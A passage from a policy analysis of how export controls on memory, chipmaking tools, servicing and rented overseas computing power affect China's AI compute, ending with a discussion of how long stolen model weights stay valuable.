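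The five-month delay between starting an HBM wafer and finishing a chip greatly reduces a year's output while production is growing quickly. If CXMT ran 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, it would process 360,000. If it instead climbs steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month, and only wafers started by the end of July become chips by the end of the year, the total for 2026 is about 86,000 wafers, plus at most 25,000 from the last months of 2025. Epoch AI says that correcting for the gradual climb and the five-month delay cut its estimate of Huawei's output using Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it had been. The memory that CXMT starts making at the end of 2026 will reach data centres around June 2027 at the earliest. Likewise, a new restriction that stopped CXMT from starting HBM wafers would not reduce the supply of finished chips for five months.

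Estimates of China's HBM production in 2026 differ several-fold.

| Estimate | Chinese HBM stacks in 2026 | Chips they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million | 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million | About 600,000 chips of the H100's class |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1 million in finished Huawei chips | 240,000 950DTs |

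The chip counts are misleading on their own, because the cheaper version of the 950DT needs only four stacks of HBM and a 910C needs eight. Epoch AI's count also covers only Huawei, which it assumes will get three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Grunewald and Akula call their figure of 7 million a best guess and highly uncertain. They assume that 70 per cent of packages work, while Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent, so packaging does not explain why they are so much more optimistic. They may have counted wafers that will not become chips until 2027.

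Events in 2026 support the low estimates. In October 2025 DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and planned large-scale production in 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In October 2026 The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that people familiar with CXMT's plans had told Reuters it would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like HBM3. As of late November, Tom's Hardware found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

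Even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 units with Chinese memory therefore looks too high for 2026, unless CXMT was quietly making HBM3 earlier in the year. Without those units, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e, just over 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that the company earned an operating margin of about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and ordinary DRAM now has higher margins than HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to shift more wafers to HBM, and their forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 already accounts for that pressure.

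Epoch AI expects that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is barely more than it is making in 2026 using stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running a stolen model, its output on Chinese HBM would grow from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's.

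Huawei could exceed these figures by continuing to use slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign of that in Huawei's published plans, but unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) describes a 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, with a quarter of the 960DT's memory speed. Huawei therefore seems to be keeping the two-version approach. The 960DT, due early in 2027, carries up to 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, so each one will use far more of the scarce HBM. Huawei has also designed its own stacked memory, which is on the draft programme of an engineering conference in February 2027, but has not disclosed who would make it or whether anyone can produce it in volume.

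Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese factories made more HBM, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, by Epoch AI's rough calculation. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation assumes that China reaches 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, but some analysts forecast only 1.4 million wafers a month.

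## Chipmaking tools: restrictions from 2019 and the fabs that kept growing

CXMT makes its memory and SMIC makes its logic dies largely on foreign machines. Five companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Withholding these tools limits what a rival can add to its fabs, but the tools already installed keep working for many years. China's spending on tools reached a record after the restrictions began. The clearest effect of the restrictions so far has been to limit how small Chinese fabs can make transistors.

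### Why a ban on tools acts slowly

A ban on finished chips costs the rival roughly its lost inflow times the time elapsed. A ban on tools leaves existing production alone and stops only its growth. If monthly output would otherwise have risen by $g$ every month, the total loss after $t$ months is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2$$

A rival loses very little computing power at first from a ban on chipmaking tools, but the loss quadruples if the ban lasts twice as long, whereas the loss from a ban on chips only doubles.

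Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If growth in 2026 is steady, monthly capacity rises by 1,250 wafers each month, which is the value of $g$. A ban that froze SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 would have reduced its total output by 22,500 wafers, or 8 per cent, after six months and by 90,000, or 14 per cent, after a year.

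Even that exaggerates how quickly a ban would work, because fabs would keep expanding as long as they had tools in storage or half installed. New plants also take years to start producing. Fujian Jinhua needed more than two years after its founding to get close to mass production. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking tools in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that the fabs it was equipping might together produce more than SMIC in 2026. After a line starts up, its engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

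### The restrictions since 2019

The first restriction was on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Chinese fabs turned to the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

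| Date | Government | Restriction | What Chinese fabs could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks the first EUV sale | All DUV machines |
| December 2020 | United States | Lists SMIC | Most tools, under licence |
| October 2022 | United States | Controls tools for advanced chips and bars Americans from supporting advanced fabs | Dutch and Japanese tools |
| Mid-2023 | Japan | Requires licences for some tools | Tools below the thresholds |
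| January 2024 | Netherlands | Stops the three best DUV immersion machines | The next model down, the NXT:1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of further DUV machines | The same machines, for fabs not classed as advanced |
| December 2024 | United States | Lists more fabs and covers tools made in many other countries | Tools from 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands |
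| April 2025 | Netherlands | Requires licences for some measuring and inspection tools | Most other tools |

Most of these rules left a large gap. Under SMIC's listing, licence applications faced a presumption of refusal only for tools uniquely needed to make chips of 10 nanometres and below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22. The House committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced ones.

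The NXT:1980i became the main gap in the controls after January 2024. The United States required a licence for it only if the buyer was one of a few advanced fabs, such as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. Any other Chinese fab could buy it freely, although the machine can make 7-nanometre chips. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled, while those for the two newest models fell to zero.

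The governments also acted at different times. Patel and colleagues write that Japanese and Dutch rules often follow American ones six months later or never, and that Chinese firms rush to import years' worth of equipment in the interval. American toolmakers lose those sales to their foreign competitors. Between 2022 and 2024, the three big American toolmakers' sales to companies then under US restrictions fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

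### Buying ahead of each rule

SEMI, the chipmaking equipment trade association, tracks equipment spending by region. Its figures for China appear in SEMI (2023), The Star's *Global semiconductor manufacturing equipment sales dip to US$106.3bil in 2023* (2024) and Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Spending in China | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
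| 2022 | $28.3 billion | −5% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | +29% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | +35% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | −0.5% |

China spent $11 billion on chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026, 7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*.

Monthly customs data show that Chinese buyers hurried to import chipmaking tools before the restrictions took effect. *China Ramps Up Semiconductor Imports Ahead of Export Restrictions* (AleksandarK) reported imports of nearly $5 billion in June and July 2023, 70 per cent more than in the same months of 2022, as the Japanese and Dutch licensing rules were arriving. In October, when BIS widened its lithography controls, imports rose 80 per cent on the year to $4.3 billion, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*.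 The sharpest jump came in December 2023, the last month before the Dutch ban on the best DUV machines. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion that month, almost eleven times as much as a year earlier, even though ASML had cancelled some shipments at Washington's request (Taipei Times, 2024).

The rush continued into 2024. China imported a record US$26 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months, while American, Japanese and Dutch officials were discussing the next round of restrictions (South China Morning Post, *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record US$26 billion this year*, 2024). By unit count, 26 per cent of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022 went to China, rising to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

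An estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs in late 2026 at 340 or more, over twice as many as at the end of 2023, so more than half arrived after the Dutch ban on the best models. The estimate probably covers only immersion machines, because China imported more than 400 Dutch lithography machines of all kinds in the five years to 2023, according to Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*.

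Stockpiling explains only part of this spending. If buyers had only ordered early, spending should have fallen once the rules took effect, but by early 2026 it hadn't. Most likely the rules left enough tools available for Chinese fabs to keep expanding, especially in older generations of chips, which SEMI names as a main destination of the money.

American firms received a good part of that money. Direct shipments of tools from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But shipments from Singapore and Malaysia, where the American toolmakers have factories, reached $9.1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* puts the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in fiscal 2025 at about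 $19 billion. Applied Materials told analysts that US restrictions closed off about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but most of the market stayed open.

### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The finest lines that a lithography machine can print depend on the wavelength of its light, $\lambda$, and on a property of its lens called the numerical aperture, $NA$. In one exposure, the centres of neighbouring lines can be no closer than

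$$p_{\min} = 2 \times 0.25 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. An EUV machine, with 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, can in theory reach 20. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart. (The names of chip generations long ago stopped matching any measurement on the chip.)

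A fab without EUV can get round the limit by multi-patterning. It prints every second line, then prints the lines in between with a second exposure, or uses extra deposition and etching steps to turn each printed line into two. Two rounds are enough for lines 40 nanometres apart. The 5-nanometre generation needs lines about 30 nanometres apart, which takes at least three rounds. TSMC used multi-patterning to make its first 7-nanometre chips before it adopted EUV, so SMIC's 2023 chip did not require a new technique.

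The method is slow and lowers yield. Each extra exposure uses machine time that could go to another wafer, and must line up with the previous pattern to within a few nanometres. Each added step can also ruin more dies. If an added step spoiled only 1 per cent of the dies, 69 such steps would halve the yield. Industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography tools at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. If a layer takes two exposures instead of one and each wafer gives half as many working chips, that layer needs four times as much machine time per working chip.

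China can sustain this for a while because it has so many machines and the state covers losses, but it can't keep shrinking transistors this way indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that, until at least the end of the decade, SMIC will remain unable to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometre-class process allows. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that with the tools they have, China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more".

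### Density held back, volume growing

The Dutch refusal of 2019 has thus had an effect, but only on the number of usable transistors SMIC gets from each wafer. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise that density by about 20 per cent, while TSMC moves through two more generations by 2029. If TSMC gets the usual 80 per cent yield and SMIC gets 40, a SMIC wafer carries about a quarter as many usable transistors.

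None of this hurt SMIC in 2019, because it had not yet reached the generation where EUV matters. An EUV ban starts to hurt a fab only when it reaches the limit of what its older machines can make. For SMIC that took between four and seven years. The lower figure accepts Grunewald's judgement that the harm was visible in 2023.

The growth in the volume of advanced chips is less certain. The House committee, which counts 16 nanometres and below as advanced, saw only "limited expansion" of China's advanced logic capacity since 2020, and put Chinese companies' share of the world market at a low single-digit percentage. Patel and colleagues call their estimate of 45,000 wafers conservative. Both can be right, because a small market share can grow quickly.

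The same gap appears in chip counts. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips domestically in 2025. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 and call the government's figure far too low. That figure may leave out the dies Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC, which could explain some of the difference.

Making AI chips takes little of this capacity. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 need about 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies, and 57 of them would work at a 40 per cent yield. Huawei would need about 37,500 wafers that year, or about 3,100 a month, which is 5 per cent of SMIC's estimated capacity. If Beijing gave AI chips priority, SMIC could lose half its advanced capacity and still make all of these dies. Memory supply currently limits production, so tighter controls on logic tools would hardly change the number of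 AI chips China makes in the next year or two.

Epoch AI expects the main constraint on Huawei to start shifting from memory to the performance of each chip by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. In that case, the lack of EUV machines will begin to matter most for China's computing power about nine years after the Dutch government withheld them. Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking logic dies, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

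### Servicing and spare parts

Installed chipmaking tools need constant upkeep. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, carry out preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. Withholding that work could reduce output from the tools China already owns, which a ban on sales cannot do.

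The United States forbids its companies and citizens to service tools in China's advanced fabs without a licence, but so far the Netherlands and Japan have let their companies carry on. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send American items to SiEn and SwaySure, two fabs with close ties to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee saw, but most of ASML's work in China needs no American permission.

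Estimates of the effect of a complete cut-off rest on opinion, since nobody has tried one on a working fab of this size. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months before yields degrade. The two estimates disagree by more than their dates suggest, because inoperable tools are a much worse outcome than falling yields.

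ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop if ASML left. The engineers who service the machines are mostly Chinese and live in China, and many work for local subcontractors, so the fabs could hire them. Some specialised repairs need people from the Netherlands, but getting parts would be the harder problem.

A DUV machine's light comes from a laser that wears out, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton supply replacements. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them instead. Unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. A country with 340 machines can also strip some to repair others, although each one it strips reduces capacity.

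The number of spare parts Chinese fabs hold is not public. They have had time to stock up since at least April 2026, when American legislators proposed to stop the servicing. A fab with a year's supply of lasers and lenses might be little affected for a year, so the 12 to 18 months could easily be too short. In a fab that had not stocked up, machines would start to fail sooner, beginning with those that had the shortest-lived parts.

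A service ban would probably reduce AI chip output soonest through its effect on CXMT's plants. SMIC could use the machines that still worked to make AI dies, but CXMT's high-bandwidth memory is already scarce, so any loss of output there would reduce the number of finished chips.

### YMTC after its listing

YMTC has been under a partial version of such a ban for four years. It is China's largest producer of NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and laptops. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022, citing the risk that it would pass American technology to Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. American toolmakers have needed a licence to supply or service it since then.

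Unlike Jinhua, YMTC did not collapse. Over 2022 to 2024 it was among the thirty largest Chinese customers of each of the five big toolmakers, though much of its buying from the American firms may predate its listing. IO+ reports that YMTC and CXMT have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. In October 2025 the House committee still called YMTC China's flagship in its field and put Chinese companies' share of the world memory market at a mid-to-high single-digit percentage.

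YMTC's survival is weak evidence about a total cut-off. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still come, and YMTC already had a working plant, whereas Jinhua had needed foreign staff to finish building one. Flash memory also suits a company with limited lithography, because its makers add capacity by stacking more layers, which depends mainly on etching and deposition. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that these are two of the fields in which Chinese toolmakers are gaining most, while lithography remains one of their weakest.

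Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 per cent of all the equipment installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is lower, just over a quarter of sales, perhaps because it measures share by value and Chinese tools are cheaper. On either estimate, a service ban would affect fewer of China's tools each year, though it would still affect nearly all the lithography machines.

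### The MATCH Act

The proposal to end foreign servicing is part of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's original design, which would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China and so close the gap around the NXT:1980i. The bill also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and would apply a presumption of refusal to tools, spare parts and technical support for all their plants.

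American officials would first have 150 days to persuade the allies to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate's version allows an extension of up to 90 days, for a maximum of about eight months (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself, through the same kind of rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government aimed to stop the bill from passing.

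By early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose consent the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the new curbs were not yet law. Negotiators had also softened the servicing clause, so that ASML and other foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban.

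ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools. A pseudonymous lithography expert told the Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese lithography company would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff and dismantle the machines to learn from them. Both effects would take years, as would most of the harm to China. The House committee disputes Dassen's argument, saying that Beijing already gives its toolmakers about as much money as they can absorb, so a ban would add little to the effort.

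If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the United States could impose the controls on foreign toolmakers between the end of May and late August 2027. If officials then refused every service licence, yields would start to degrade between mid-2028 and early 2029, on the 12-to-18-month estimate. The House committee believes that existing law already allows the government to extend its controls to foreign tools. If it is right, a president could skip the negotiations, which would save eight months and give Chinese fabs that much less time to buy parts.

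## Rented computing power abroad: the rule of November 2026

Rented computing power is the part of China's supply that others can withdraw fastest. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre loses access to them on the day the owner ends the contract, whereas chips it owns keep working until they wear out. It also cannot stockpile computing time to soften the loss.

China could also lose its rented computing power abroad all at once. A ban on chip sales that cut China's inflow by 400,000 H100e a year would take about sixteen months to leave it with 513,000 H100e less than it would otherwise have. ChinaTalk's median estimate of Chinese rentals abroad is 1.03 million H100e, so ending half of those rentals would have the same effect immediately.

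Before November 2026 most exporters thought American law allowed such contracts. In October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered leasing computing time to one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

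### What the rule requires

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS may still revise it after a comment period that ends in mid-January. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same applies if the data centre's customers are headquartered in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

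BIS sets the limit at 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP is total processing performance, the measure of arithmetic speed that BIS already used for single chips, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips to which these customers have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the line at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s.}$$

It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced, would have let each customer import more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

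Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when a data centre's customer, whatever its nationality, uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

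A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. This provision will slow the growth of rental capacity in those countries but will not reduce existing capacity.

BIS will review applications case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean that the agency is open to granting them. Jinhua, by contrast, faced a presumption of refusal.

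### Chips that are already running

When installed chips start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), whoever holds the chips must get a licence, including American-owned operators and operators that had no part in importing the chips.

Operators that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the warning that those without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

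So the stated penalty for an operator that does nothing is that it may be unable to get more American hardware. BIS has not ordered anyone to switch off a chip or cancel a contract. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift. BIS also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision on 17 February.

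How much this threat deters an operator depends on its plans. A cloud company that wants to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips has a lot to lose if it is cut off, and will probably drop its Chinese customers if it gets no licence. A company with one full building and a long contract with a Chinese tenant has less to lose, and might keep serving that tenant until the chips are obsolete.

Such operators could also be liable for chips they imported years ago. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always required a licence for chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

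That reading may not survive a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable, and WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law.

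### How much could be withdrawn

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is less certain than the amount they own. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper figure, King took the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted the chips that went to China, to companies that don't rent out computing power, and to the leading American AI developers. China would have to rent everything left on the market to reach 9 million. The lower figure is the total of deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

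King concludes that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 per cent to China's computing power, and that ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100e would add at least 80 per cent. Those percentages imply that China has at most about 1.25 million H100e at home. If it instead has the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's inventory, the additions are smaller but still large, at 37 and 57 per cent.

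Suppose half of the rented chips are gone by 17 February because operators fail to get licences or choose not to apply for them. The table is based on an assumed 1.8 million H100e inside China.

| Estimate of rented compute | Rented (H100e) | Withdrawn (H100e) | Fall in China's deployed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 300,000 | 13% |
| King, reported deals | 670,000 | 335,000 | 14% |
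| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | 513,000 | 18% |
| ChinaTalk, high end | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 25% |

This would be an absolute fall in computing power. A ban on chip sales would not cause one while Chinese factories make more chips than the country retires. The fall would come three months after the rule took effect, whereas Huawei's memory stockpile lasted 18 to 24 months. In the median case, with 9 per cent of domestic chips retiring each year, Chinese factories adding 880,000 H100e a year would restore the earlier total in about nine months. At 500,000 a year, they would take about twenty months.

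Chinese chipmakers may come in nearer the lower figure, partly because of the same rule. The rule also restricted how Chinese designers can have chips made abroad, and in November TSMC suspended some of their orders for advanced chips, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Losing rented chips would hurt the training of new Chinese models more than the use of a stolen one. Chinese developers rent abroad largely to train, and a state that had stolen a model would run it at home rather than on a foreign company's servers, where the operator might discover it. The state would still be affected indirectly, because companies that had lost access to chips abroad would compete for those in China.

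It is hard to tell how tight domestic capacity would then become. If only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, as Corvino assumed, there is ample spare capacity. But a person with knowledge of Moonshot, a Beijing developer that prefers to rent its training capacity abroad, told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss of rented capacity abroad. Either the idle fraction is smaller than Corvino assumed, or the idle chips belong to other companies or are poorly suited to training.

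### What could blunt the rule

BIS anticipated that companies might split a rental into pieces below the threshold. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that sites that pool their resources count as one, even if their only links are digital. To keep a million H100e without a licence, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, which seems unworkable for the industry as a whole.

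A single developer could still use 757 H100s, which is below the limit, to do the arithmetic of DeepSeek's final V3 training run in about five months. Running a finished model takes fewer chips. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and leave room for its working memory. A data centre can lease out 94 such servers without a licence, enough to run 47 copies, each answering many users at once.

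The rule also omits some large data centres. National Law Review points out that the new control does not by its terms apply to Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. BIS also exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance, the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's count of rented chips, depends on such systems. An inspector would need access to the servers to tell whether they were ranking videos or running a language model.

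Switching to hardware outside American control would help little. The rule covers most advanced chips made abroad with US technology, so the main alternative is the processors that SMIC makes for Chinese designers. Those are already scarce, and a Chinese company gains no computing power by installing them in Malaysia instead of at home.

Licences could weaken the rule more than any of this. BIS issued the rule, but its press release describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of division within the government. President Trump has an interest in calm relations with Beijing. Asked about the delay in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese customers, he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid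 a "blow up" with China.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slow enforcement can be. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over suspected export violations, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary was still complaining that Commerce had acted late. Operators that expect cases to take two years may not treat a 90-day deadline as urgent. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status, so it may try to make host governments do some of the enforcement.

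One advantage of granting licences now is that BIS could suspend them after a theft. If the operators have already ended their Chinese contracts by the time a theft comes to light, there will be no rented compute left to withdraw. The rule also lets BIS write to individual companies to tell them that they need a licence for particular transactions, which would be faster than drafting another rule.

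### The first weeks

By early December 2026 nobody could measure any effect of the rule on China's computing power. The deadline for existing operators was more than two months away, and BIS had published guidance on it only on 1 December. So far, companies and officials have described only their expectations and plans.

Tencent was the most pessimistic of the large companies. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power to work with, regardless of when they had begun leasing abroad, and that the training of Tencent's next models would probably be delayed, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba was still assessing the consequences, and its chief executive said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

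Both companies and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

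GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If both reports are right, the November 2026 rule began limiting the growth of rented compute within weeks, well before it removed any existing capacity.

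A few days before the rule came out, Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Beijing called the rule economic coercion. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforces the rule.

Delays to new Chinese models will be poor evidence of the rule's effect, because American developers have also been making it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. A source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the delay, and that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten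 Chinese AI model development*). The rule came too late to have caused much of a delay in a model due that month. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the safeguards would affect updates to existing models first, and that the loss of remote computing power would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagships (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

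Moonshot may offer the earliest test. It has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the next would normally arrive around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations expects it around mid-2027 if the company loses all its foreign computing power. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe, where the 12 million limit applies as in Malaysia.

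## How long stolen model weights stay valuable

Apart from cancelled rentals, the controls described so far take between several months and several years to reduce a rival's computing power. Whether that is soon enough depends on the useful period of the stolen weights, the time during which they give the thief something it could not get otherwise. That period varies with the state's reason for wanting the weights. It might want to own the best model in the world, to give its own AI researchers a capable assistant, or to gain only one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

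### Owning the best model

A new model seldom stays the best for long. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model led at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. A thief who copied a model halfway through a typical lead would have the leading model for less than a month.

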